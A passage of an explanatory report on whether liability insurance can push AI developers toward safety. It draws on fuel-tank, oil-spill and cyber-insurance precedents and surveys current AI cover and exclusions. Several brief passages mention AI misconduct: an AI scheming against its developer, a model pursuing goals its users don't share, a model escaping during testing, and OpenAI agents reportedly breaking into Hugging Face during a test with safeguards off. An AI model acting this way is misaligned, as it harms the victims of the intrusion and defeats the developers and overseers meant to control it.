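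The findings also depend on what the researcher counts as pollution. The Chinese policies mainly cover sudden accidents, while emissions data mostly record a factory's routine releases. An insurer that doesn't cover routine emissions has no reason to make a factory reduce them. A fall in these emissions could therefore come from something other than the insurer's incentives, and a rise wouldn't show that accidents had become more common.

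The Michigan result is much easier to interpret than those of the Chinese studies, because every owner in Michigan had to switch on the same day and Yin and colleagues counted the leaks that the insurers paid for. The Chinese studies do little to strengthen or weaken the Michigan result.

### Why insurers stopped covering pollution

In the 1960s, an American business's ordinary liability policy could cover pollution. From 1973, the standard policy excluded pollution unless the release was "sudden and accidental". This exception was meant to keep cover for a burst pipe but not for years of seepage.

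In 1980, Congress passed the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up old waste sites. Liability was strict and retroactive, so a company could owe money for waste it had dumped legally in the 1950s. The government could also usually collect the whole bill from any one contributor. A company that had supplied 5% of the waste at a site could end up paying for the entire cleanup if the others had gone out of business.

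The companies turned to their old policies. Some courts decided that "sudden" could mean unexpected, and insurers had to pay for pollution that had seeped out over decades. The insurers had set the premiums for those policies long before the law existed. Inspecting a company in 1985 could not change how careful it had been in 1955, so insurers could only fight the claims and stop selling the cover. In the mid-1980s they replaced the 1973 clause with one that excluded nearly all pollution.

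The Insurance Research Council's *Research Publications* describe an industry study of why a broad market for separate pollution policies was slow to develop. According to the study, the causes were Superfund, court trends that made the risk hard to assess, a lack of customers, and adverse selection, in which the companies keenest to buy cover were the ones most likely to need it.

This is why owners of fuel tanks complained in the late 1980s that they couldn't find insurance, and why so many states created funds. By the time Michigan closed its fund, several insurers would cover tanks. They were now insuring a specific piece of equipment against future leaks, and could judge it against a federal standard. Compulsory cover also reduced adverse selection, because careful owners had to buy it too.

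Retroactive liability can't improve past behaviour, and it discourages insurers from covering future risks. It may still be fair, since somebody has to pay for the cleanup and the polluter is an obvious choice. But legislators who want insurers to supervise AI developers should avoid imposing it for models released under older rules.

### Tankers and the oil spill fund

Insurers that threaten to leave a market don't always leave for good. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Under the act, a tanker could trade in American waters only if its owner proved it could pay for a spill up to the legal limit. The limit for a large tanker was originally $1,200 per gross ton, or $120 million for a ship of 100,000 gross tons.

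Most shipowners insured their spill liability through mutuals. The mutuals were willing to keep covering spills, but they refused to sign the guarantees the law required. A guarantor had to let victims sue it directly, and it couldn't use most of the defences an insurer normally has against its client. The mutuals feared paying for spills they had never agreed to cover. Shipowners warned that tankers might stop delivering oil to the United States.

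The Coast Guard held to a deadline of late December 1994 for tankers. New companies formed to sell the guarantees, and tankers kept delivering oil. The companies took on less risk than it appeared, because the mutuals still paid for ordinary spills and a guarantor mainly had to worry about cases where the mutual refused to pay. The episode shows that a firm mandate can create a supplier for a guarantee that established insurers dislike when the liability is capped and somebody else covers most of it, but it isn't evidence that new insurers would appear for a risk that nobody covers.

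The law also relies on the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays for cleanup and damage when the spiller can't be found, won't pay, or has reached its liability limit. A flat tax on oil finances the fund, so money is available even if the shipowner is insolvent, but the tax doesn't vary with the tanker's safety. Refiners and importers pay the tax, so the shipowner may pay none of it.

The fund can bill the spiller afterwards, which preserves some reason to be careful, but it can normally bill only up to the liability limit. If the ship of 100,000 gross tons causes a $300 million spill, its owner and insurer owe $120 million and the fund pays $180 million. A faster response that kept the damage to $200 million would save the fund $100 million and the owner nothing.

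A government could charge safer ships less, but then it would have to inspect and rate them as an insurer does. Michigan's old tank fund could have done the same for tanks, but it didn't. A federal official told Yin and colleagues that state funds didn't necessarily use their power to withhold money from owners who broke the technical rules, partly because the pollution would then stay in the ground. For tankers, Congress dealt with much of the risk directly by requiring double hulls, so it is hard to say how much the insurance requirement did to prevent spills.

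### Would it work for frontier AI?

Michigan's insurers could learn most of what they needed from a tank's age, material, number of walls and history of leaks. An AI insurer can take measurements too, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards or how well the developer protects the files that contain the model, but predicting future claims from them is much harder. Insurers may learn to do this fairly soon for chatbots that harm their users, since those victims are already suing. They will learn more slowly for AI-assisted attacks, because victims often can't tell that a model was involved. Tank insurers benefited from a law that required owners to report every leak.

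Insurers also had many leaks to learn from. Michigan had more than 1,600 a year in the early 1990s. Disasters at the few frontier developers would be much too rare to learn from in this way. The thousands of businesses that use AI are more like petrol stations, and insurers could learn from their small, frequent losses. But unlike petrol stations, whose tanks leak separately, many of these businesses depend on the same few models, so one fault could cause correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once.

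Tank owners knew how to deal with corrosion. A double-walled tank of non-corroding material reduced the risk to almost nothing and came with a 30-year corrosion warranty. Some precautions for AI are also well understood, including protecting model files from theft, keeping logs and watching for accounts that misuse the system. An insurer could check these much as it checks a tank. But nobody sells a similar warranty against a model pursuing goals that its users don't share, and insurers can't require developers to fix this problem because no fix exists.

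Price is a bigger obstacle, because at ordinary premium rates no discount would repay a frontier developer for delaying a model. Premiums for tanks were small, but a discount could repay the owner because the precaution was also inexpensive. A double-walled tank cost $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic one, and the premiums it saved over thirty years had a present value of more than $5,300 at the time of purchase.

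The insurer would have to threaten to refuse cover, as one insurer in Michigan did from 1975 with bare steel tanks. The threat worked for tanks and oil wells partly because nobody needed any particular operator. When a leaky station closed, drivers went to another one nearby, and when a bad oil producer left, another company usually took over its wells. There are only a few frontier developers, and a government that regards them as important to national security might well overrule an insurer that tried to shut one down.

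## Did cyber insurance make computers safer?

Cyber insurance pays for losses from attacks on computer systems, such as data breaches and ransomware (where criminals lock a company's files and demand money). The sceptics use cyber insurance as their main evidence because its insurers also had to judge a technology that changed quickly and was hard to inspect. These insurers have pushed many clients to adopt basic safeguards, but there is little good evidence that those clients suffered fewer attacks as a result. The lawyers that insurers supply have also made it harder to learn from the attacks that succeed.

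### The hope in 2012

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought together 60 insurers, risk managers, security experts, academics and officials to ask why so few companies bought cyber insurance. The department wanted the market to grow because it hoped insurers would discover which protections worked and charge well-protected companies lower premiums. One participant compared good security practices to sprinkler systems, which make a building cheaper to insure. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, both government and industry thought insurers could identify and encourage good security better than regulators could. Insurers had claims data and could revise their requirements at every annual renewal, while a single regulation might take years.

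Some participants in a Department of Homeland Security workshop already doubted that cyber insurance would make computers safer. The department's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012) records one insurer's warning that a company will probably choose the insurer with the less stringent assessment. Another insurer agreed with a technology specialist that insurers were "making it up as they go along" when they set prices. A fire safety engineer noted that arson causes only about 7% of American fires. Hackers, by contrast, attack on purpose and change their methods.

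Thomas Finan, who ran the department's insurance initiative until December 2015, told Congress in March 2016 that insurers might one day find the equivalent of sprinklers but were "not there yet". In *Statement of Thomas Michael Finan* (2016), he explained that underwriters did not typically spend weeks testing a company's defences. They usually asked 20 to 25 basic questions, which eliminated only the worst-prepared applicants.

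### Questionnaires and revenue

The questionnaires later grew longer, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that they still miss what matters. A company can truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. An attacker may need only one of those accounts. Insurers could send experts to check, but Schwarcz and Wolff say many stick with questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients.

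Because most cyber insurers lack a good measure of clients' security, they price policies by revenue and industry, so better protection rarely lowers the premium. But Finan describes a growing number of underwriters who tried to judge care more directly, by looking at whether a company's leaders understood their risks and spent money on the right ones.

Insurers also lacked data. From the early 2000s, state laws made companies tell people when a breach exposed their personal information, so insurers could learn how often this happened and what it cost. Companies did not have to report most other attacks. An insurer at the 2012 meeting guessed that only about 5% of cyber incidents were public, and said insurers were reluctant to share their own records with rivals. The department then hosted discussions for years about an anonymous incident database but did not build one. In 2022, Congress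 passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents to the government.

Ransomware exposed how little insurers knew about cyber risk. Claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. One underwriter later admitted to rebuilding the company's ransomware model from personal understanding "and not from real data".

### The reports that nobody writes

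That underwriter spoke to Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, a study based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. It contains the sceptics' most detailed evidence, which concerns what happens after an attack.

The victim often calls a lawyer from its insurer's approved list. The lawyer hires a forensic firm to work out how the attackers got in. American law protects some communications made for legal advice or in preparation for a lawsuit, so the lawyer hopes to keep the firm's findings from anyone who later sues. In 2020, a court ruled that Capital One, a bank that had suffered a large breach, could not keep such a report confidential because it served business purposes more than legal ones. Many lawyers concluded that it was safest not to have a report written.

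All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half normally told the forensic firm not to write one. Lawyers who specialised in breaches and got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to do this. One investigator said lawyers asked him for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

Even when investigators wrote a report, lawyers often kept recommendations out of it. If a report lists nine improvements and the client makes only three, a plaintiff in a later lawsuit can ask about the other six. But without written recommendations, the client's security staff have no document to show the managers who control the budget. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the victim had been well protected, so the worst security failures were less likely to be documented.

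Insurers almost never received written findings. Lawyers briefed them by phone instead, and some insurers complained that the information was too vague or inaccurate to improve their underwriting. They mostly put up with this because they would have to pay if a written report helped a plaintiff win, and because a client might leave an insurer that demanded one. A report that costs an insurer $2 million in one lawsuit could prevent larger losses among its other clients, but the lawsuit is a definite threat, and rivals may share the benefit.

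These practices may be partly a habit from the data breaches that insurers first covered, where lawsuits were among the largest costs. A 2015 study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite put the average legal bill at $1.07 million per breached company. Ransomware has been the main source of claims since about 2018, and Woods, Böhme and colleagues rate its litigation risk as low in *Lessons Lost* (2023). They also say that insurance helps companies, especially small ones, plan their response to an attack, and that the net effect of putting lawyers in charge is hard to evaluate. A few insurers had begun to demand reports before paying, and one had drafted a policy that required them.

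### Trout's reply

Trout accepts that secrecy has done harm, but he thinks insurers have learned to manage cyber risk better than the sceptics think. Insurers have largely agreed to require multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. Trout adds that they now scan clients' systems continuously, partly through cloud companies that already hold much of the information, instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire.

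He also argues that insurers have priced the risk well overall, as measured by their loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. An insurer that earns $100 million in premiums and pays $50 million in claims has a loss ratio of 50%, and the rest covers expenses and profit. Trout gives 40% to 60% as the usual target. A ratio above 90% suggests that premiums were too low or claims were unexpectedly high.

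In 2017, the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses and WannaCry about $60 million, yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance was only 32.4%, lower than in earlier years. The ratio was low partly because companies claimed much of the loss under other kinds of insurance. Merck, a drug company, claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property insurance. Trout's other example is a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed computers around the world in 2024. It cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in cyber premiums.

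Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, which he says insurers had failed to consider, and notes that ratios and premiums have since returned to earlier levels. The pandemic may well have made losses worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019.

Even a steady loss ratio doesn't show that clients became safer. For example, an insurer might have 1,000 clients that each pay $20,000 a year, for a total of $20 million. If 50 of them suffer attacks costing $200,000 each, the insurer pays out $10 million and its loss ratio is 50%. If the number of attacks doubles the next year, the ratio rises to 100%. The insurer can then double its premiums, which brings the ratio back to 50% even though twice as many clients are being attacked. It could also return the ratio to 50% by keeping premiums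 the same and excluding half the losses from coverage.

Trout concedes that these ratios are weak evidence of whether insurers price individual clients correctly, and that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes helped keep the business profitable. His figures are good evidence that insurers can survive a new and fast-changing risk, but not evidence against Schwarcz and Wolff's view that insurers will stay solvent without making anyone safer.

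### Are insured companies attacked less?

Comparing insured companies with uninsured ones would not show whether cyber insurance made computers safer. Insurers reject some badly protected applicants, so their clients might suffer fewer attacks even if insurance changed nothing. Large companies may buy more insurance and also attract more attackers, which would bias the comparison the other way. Researchers need an event like Michigan's switch to private insurance for underground fuel tanks, which forced every owner to buy cover at the same time.

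The evidence that cyber insurance makes computers safer is weak. In 2023, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods described the evidence that insurers improve security as "quite limited". FIR Risk Advisory's *When Insurance Becomes a Security Tool* summarises a 2025 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, on healthcare organisations, in which 80% of respondents reported adding safeguards, staff or audits specifically to qualify for cover or reduce their premiums. This suggests that security spending does matter to insurers, but it doesn't show how many attacks the changes prevented.

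Insurers' own figures are encouraging too. According to an industry report quoted in Carrier Management (2025), insured losses from ransomware fell in 2025, partly because clients detected attacks earlier. An attack that gets as far as stealing and locking data can cost 1,000 times as much as one the victim stops early, so clients could suffer just as many break-ins and still lose far less. But clients might have bought better detection even without insurance, since ransomware gave every company a reason to.

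The Geneva Association (2026), an insurers' think tank, concludes that insurers do influence their clients' security, but its full report calls cyber insurance a "still under-realised" way to govern risk. The association also cites a finding that 92% of the losses clients reported were covered, which measures compensation rather than prevention.

Attackers' use of AI could make all these results out of date. If a model lets criminals lock files within minutes of breaking in, software that raised the alarm in time in 2025 may now be too slow. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, so it isn't obvious whether losses will rise or fall.

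### What would carry over to AI

The same secrecy would probably follow a serious AI accident, because a developer's lawyers would have the same reasons to stop engineers from writing down which safeguard failed. Trout proposes requiring more transparency and cites breach notification laws as a success. But the practices that Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods describe developed under those laws, which require a company to disclose only limited information about a breach. A reporting law for AI would have to cover what caused an incident as well as that it happened. For cyberattacks, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose that the law keep a company's response documents confidential but require it to disclose specific forensic evidence. Something similar could work for AI, provided victims could still get the evidence they need to sue.

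Inspection should be easier to pay for when insuring frontier AI than it is in cyber insurance. Suppose a thorough test costs $80,000. An insurer that charges $100,000 for a $10 million cyber policy can't afford the test, but one that charges a frontier developer $10 million for $1 billion of cover could pay for many. There are only a few frontier developers, so one team could get to know them all. The testers can also attack the model directly, whereas a large company's network contains thousands of machines with different settings.

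Schwarcz and Wolff nevertheless think AI systems will be harder to assess, because insurers lack the experts and nobody agrees on the right safeguards. Having few clients also weakens an insurer's bargaining position. An insurer with 5,000 clients can turn away one that refuses an inspection, but an insurer with five may give in unless every other insurer would require the same inspection.

AI accidents may be easier to predict than cyberattacks because hackers look for ways around insurers' safeguards, while malfunctions don't. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do fairly well with crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough to count, but doubt this will extend to most newer systems, which change too quickly. Trout notes another exception, an AI system that schemes against its developer, which would be an adversary much like a hacker.

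### Can a crude premium slow risky activity?

Trout expects a premium that rises with the scale of a developer's business to slow its expansion, even if insurers can't tell how careful the developer is. Car insurance priced by mileage similarly gives even a reckless driver a reason to drive less. The size of the effect depends on the rate. Suppose a developer pays 0.1% of its yearly revenue for insurance, and releasing a model early would add $2 billion to that revenue and $200 million to the harm the developer can expect to cause. Its premium would rise by only $2 million. To make the developer pay for the extra harm, the insurer would have to charge 10% of the new revenue, which it would have no reason to do if the policy excluded most of that harm.

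Cyber insurance is not an encouraging precedent, because a hospital can't stop using computers when its premium doubles. AI developers have more choice about when to release a model, but their revenue is a poor measure of the risks they take. A developer may earn nothing directly from a model it gives away, and a model that escapes during testing has not yet earned any revenue. A premium based on computing power or on how widely the developer uses its own models would reflect those risks better, if the insurer could verify the figures.

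## What insurance can AI developers buy today?

Frontier developers can buy some liability insurance, though far less than they could owe. Most businesses that only use AI still have cover for AI accidents because their ordinary policies don't mention AI, but many insurers now have permission to remove that cover.

### What the developers have

The best-known figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the insurance broker Aon. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the newspaper's sources disagreed about the amount, with one saying it was much lower. The figure is also more than a year old, and even $300 million is small for a company facing copyright suits that could cost it billions.

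A large company can buy several billion dollars of cover for its buildings. Insurers won't commit that much to a frontier developer, largely because of correlated losses. Kevin Kalinich of Aon worries that one developer's mistake could cause "1,000 or 10,000 losses" among the businesses that use its model. An insurer that covers the developer may also cover many of those businesses.

A claim can far exceed such a policy. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the money came from Anthropic's own balance sheet. Sellers's *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) says only that insurance "didn't fully pay for" the settlement, so insurers may have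 contributed something. Either way, no insurer stood to lose anything like $1.5 billion, so none had a financial incentive of that size to ask how Anthropic got its training books.

A policy this size would also cost a developer little relative to its revenue. At ordinary technology rates, the premium for $300 million of cover would be at most $9 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day, so it would earn that premium in under two and a half hours. Insurers may well charge frontier developers more than the usual rate, but even a 10% rate would mean a premium of $30 million, or about eight hours' revenue.

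OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives to insure themselves. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition", because the developer is still setting aside its own money. An outside reinsurer might take on part of the risk, and might question the developer before doing so.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26, 2026. It warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (reported in Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also states that the company's current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns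 Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic says a single insurer or even the whole industry may lack the money or the expertise to cover the harm.

Companies selling shares have a strong incentive to list everything that could go wrong, because investors can sue over an omitted risk. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic knows what its policies cover and what its brokers have been able to find.

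The remark about expertise matters as much as the one about money. A government could add its own money above the insurers' and leave the inspecting to them, but they couldn't do it without people who understand frontier models.

Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if evaluations or monitoring show that a model needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position. As long as developers can operate without insurance, insurers can't remove that disadvantage by requiring the same testing of every developer.

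### Losses that developers pass to their customers

Developers also limit what they owe through their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS says Anthropic and others offer comparable terms. Suppose an accounting firm pays $40,000 a year for a model, and an error by the model costs the firm $1 million. The firm can recover at most $40,000 from the developer. (The main exception is intellectual property. Several developers promise to cover customers whom someone sues for infringement.)

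These caps bind only the customers who agreed to them. If a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital that has no contract with the developer, the hospital can sue for its whole loss, though it may be hard to prove its case. So the contracts do little to protect a developer from claims over the harms that people worry about most with frontier AI. They mainly shift everyday losses to businesses, which then turn to their own insurers.

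### Cover that nobody priced

Those businesses usually have a commercial general liability policy, which pays when a company's products or operations injure people or damage property. They may also have separate policies for professional mistakes and cyberattacks. Most of these policies don't mention AI, so an accident involving AI is covered like any other. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*

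Silent cover is convenient for the business, but it leaves the insurer with a risk it never examined. Lyons gives the example of an AI camera system on a production line. Where a tired human inspector might miss one faulty item, a badly adjusted camera can pass an entire faulty batch and lead to thousands of identical claims.

Insurers have started to respond by writing exclusions. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional ones for generative AI in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists what each removes:

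| ISO form | What the policy no longer covers if generative AI caused it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the section on products and completed work |

Suppose a toy maker uses a chatbot to draft its assembly instructions, and a child is hurt because the chatbot left out a warning. Under a silent policy, the insurer would pay. Under CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse because the injury arose out of generative AI, and the toy maker would respond that an employee approved the instructions. Under CG 40 48, the insurer would still pay, because that endorsement doesn't exclude bodily injury.

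Some insurers have written broader clauses of their own. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the child's lawyer wrongly alleged that a chatbot had drafted the instructions, the insurer could refuse coverage based on the allegation alone.

### Permission to exclude

In most of this market, insurers must file new policy wording with state regulators before using it. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, according to an April article in The Information cited by CSIS.

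Neither number measures how many businesses have lost cover. After a regulator approves an exclusion, the insurer still decides whether to use it and for which clients, and the change normally takes effect only when a client renews its policy. AIG, for example, obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. An insurer could also add the exclusion to software companies' policies but not to bakeries'.

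Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that the growing number of filings probably means insurers will adopt the exclusions soon. CSIS similarly thinks the exclusions could become normal for the first time in the next round of renewals. That seems likely enough, since insurers don't usually file wording they never expect to use. But these are forecasts, and CSIS accepts that there is general agreement that existing policies cover AI.

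CSIS also reproduces a Geneva Association table that makes insurers' retreat from AI risks look further along than it is. The table compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "excluded", but many of those exclusions have little to do with AI. Patent infringement, for instance, has always needed a specialist policy, so the table marks it excluded under most other kinds of insurance. The table also shows that general and product liability policies can still cover injuries and property damage from defective AI, which is the cover the ISO forms could remove.

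The next exclusions will concern AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. ISO confirmed on July 10, 2026 that it was drafting these exclusions. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents did and $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI has not agreed. A review of the incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover what an agent does.

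### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell cover that names AI. As CSIS describes them, the products differ a good deal in what makes them pay:

| Seller | Main buyers | What the policy pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Companies relying on a particular AI system | The system's accuracy falling below an agreed level |
| Armilla | Businesses exposed to AI errors | Poor performance, false or inaccurate output, and regulatory violations |
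| Testudo | Medium and large businesses using generative AI | Lawsuits brought while the policy is in force |
| AXA XL | Companies building or running their own generative models | Tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights, and violations of the EU's AI Act |

Armilla, which underwrites on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, offers up to $25 million of cover per client. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. Its clients include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Larger insurers have also begun to adapt their ordinary products. In June 2026 CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its lines, and underwriters at Beazley now ask standard questions about how a client governs its use of AI.

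AXA XL's cover excludes companies that only use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT. A company that controls its model is easier to insure because it can show the underwriter where the training data came from and how it tested the results, while a company that rents a model lacks that information.

### From application to policy

Munich Re has the clearest method. It has sold its AI cover, aiSure, since 2018, and one of its policies insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself. With invented numbers, a policy of this kind could work as follows:

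1. A company that sells a tool for spotting false income documents applies for cover. It defines the task precisely, so that both sides can agree later on what counts as an error.
2. The insurer runs the tool on 10,000 old mortgage applications whose true answers are known. The tool gets 4% of them wrong.
3. They agree that the policy will pay if the error rate over a year exceeds 6%. The payment is $1,000 for each error above that level, up to $5 million.
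4. Over the year the tool screens 200,000 applications and gets 7% wrong. That is 14,000 errors, 2,000 more than the policy allows for, so the insurer pays $2 million.

Nobody has to prove that the seller was careless, or even that a particular error hurt anyone. The insurer can set a sensible price because its test closely resembles the job the tool will do. It also has reason to test carefully, since a tool with an actual error rate of 7% will cost it $2 million.

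This works because the failures, unlike disasters, are frequent and easy to count. The policy is closer to a product guarantee than to liability insurance, because it pays for measured errors rather than for damages a court orders the seller to pay third parties.

### What these tests miss

If the mortgage tool runs on a frontier developer's model, the insurer needs to know how often the tool is wrong, but it can find that out without asking how the developer trained the model, who could steal it, or what the developer's own AI agents do inside the company. If the tool performs badly, its seller might switch to another model. That gives developers some reason to make their models reliable at ordinary work, but they would have that reason even without insurance.

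The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was internally testing models with their safeguards switched off. Even a thorough test of a customer's mortgage tool could not have revealed the danger. Insurers also have trouble examining some of the most dangerous models. Anthropic, for example, restricts access to Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such limited releases leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

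Scrutiny of a developer's training and security would have to come from the developer's own insurers. OpenAI's reported cover is large enough that its insurers may well have asked about both, since policies above $100 million get the most attention. There is no public evidence that they inspected its training runs or made any safeguard a condition of cover.

### Regulating by withdrawal

CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of how American businesses use AI, and that they currently regulate "by withdrawal". In its view, a business that can't insure an activity often can't do it. Insurers could cover businesses that adopt certain safeguards, but most of the industry is instead securing the right to refuse everyone.

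Its best example is from 2012, when the United States and Europe cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, so the tankers could not unload and Iran's exports fell sharply.

But the loss of insurance stopped the tankers because ports demanded proof of insurance. Some businesses that use AI face similar demands, since large customers routinely refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. Frontier developers don't face such demands. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept releasing models with cover far smaller than the claims against them, so the withdrawal of insurers has not stopped them.

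Withdrawing silent cover could still make some businesses more careful, because it gives them a reason to think about AI accidents that they may not have had before. Under silent cover, the insurer pays for AI accidents without having asked about AI or charged for it, which is close to the worst case for moral hazard. Trout (2025) calls it a "net hazard effect" when insurance increases harm overall.

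The benefit depends on whether the client can pay. An AI scheduling system might make a dangerous error that causes a patient $3 million of harm. A hospital group with $2 billion in assets would have to pay for this itself if its policy excluded AI, so it would have more reason to check the system, and the patient would still be paid. A small clinic with $500,000 and the same exclusion would be judgment-proof, and the patient could go without the other $2.5 million.

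Withdrawal does much less to make the models themselves safer, because a blanket exclusion treats every model alike. If the clinic switches to a model that makes half as many errors, its insurer still won't cover the next error, so the exclusion gives the safer model's developer no advantage. In principle, developers will improve their models if businesses that can't get insurance buy less AI. But for insurance to bring a safer developer more customers, insurers would have to cover some models and refuse others, or charge different prices for them.

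For frontier developers, insurers' withdrawal mostly leaves losses uninsured. It probably makes businesses that use AI somewhat more careful, but also makes people injured by small companies less likely to be compensated. CSIS worries mainly about a third effect, slower adoption. Slower adoption might prevent some harm, but it would also delay uses of AI that make people safer.

### China's state-backed cover

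China's government wants insurance to speed up AI adoption. In March 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priority sectors. The guidelines call for a national system of reserves to support the new policies, and for pilot schemes in three regions, including the area around Beijing. Premiums for technology insurance grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with about 7% for the Chinese insurance industry as a whole.

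The state-controlled insurer PICC sells generative AI policies that cover claims that AI-generated content infringed someone's intellectual property, misused their likeness or damaged their reputation. Such cover may well persuade a hesitant company to use AI, but it gives an insurer little reason to inspect how a frontier model was trained or what the model could help a criminal do.

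## What can be done about AI harms that no insurer will cover?

The $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly has would pay for 0.003% of a $10 trillion disaster. Insurers won't sell anything close to $10 trillion of cover and no developer owns that much, so neither premiums nor the fear of lawsuits gives a developer much financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Several proposals are meant to give developers that reason, but they differ in whether the developer would pay anything before a disaster happened.

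### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five concern the losses, which should happen at random and often enough for an insurer to estimate their frequency. Their average size should be predictable, the insurer should be able to survive the largest one, and the client shouldn't know much more about the risk than the insurer does. Two concern the market. Clients must be able to afford a premium that covers the insurer's costs, and the policy limit must suit both sides. The last two require the cover to be legal and consistent with public policy.

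The Geneva Association (2025) applied these criteria to generative AI. In its assessment, three stand out as violated under traditional insurance models: the largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too big and hard to estimate, and clients know far more than insurers about how they use AI. To show how much losses vary, CSIS cites C$812 in a dispute over Air Canada's chatbot and $1.5 billion in Anthropic's copyright settlement. This range exaggerates how unpredictable any one risk is, because CSIS treats both cases as the same kind of failure when misinforming a passenger has little in common with copying books.

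The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, and they mostly concern ordinary businesses that use generative AI. Some experts are more optimistic. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey predicted in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow, as it did for cyber insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by the AI insurance start-up AIUC, argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates. These optimists may well be right about everyday losses, but a policy with a $5 billion limit would leave 99.95% of a $10 trillion disaster uncovered.

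### Losses that are too big or come all at once

Insurers told Trout that a frontier developer might find a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a steep 6% to 10% of the limit per year. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. No insurer could honour a $10 trillion policy, because all American property and liability insurers together have roughly $1 trillion of capital, and they need it for every other risk they cover.

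Smaller losses can also ruin an insurer if they are correlated. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 million in a year because of an AI error. The insurer will pay an average of $100 million a year. If the errors are independent, it will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million, so it can set a premium and keep a modest reserve. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and each year there is a 1 in 100 chance of a fault that costs every one of them $1 million. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. Selling more policies makes the insurer's results steadier when errors are independent, but it increases the loss in a bad year when they share a cause.

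An insurer could limit this danger by covering fewer businesses that use the same model, but it would first have to know which model each business uses. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in policies that don't mention AI, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

### Risks that nobody has thought of

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging extra. Trout notes that this didn't change even after earlier attacks cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks caused about $80 billion in total damage. Insurers bore $32.5 billion of that, more than for any previous event.

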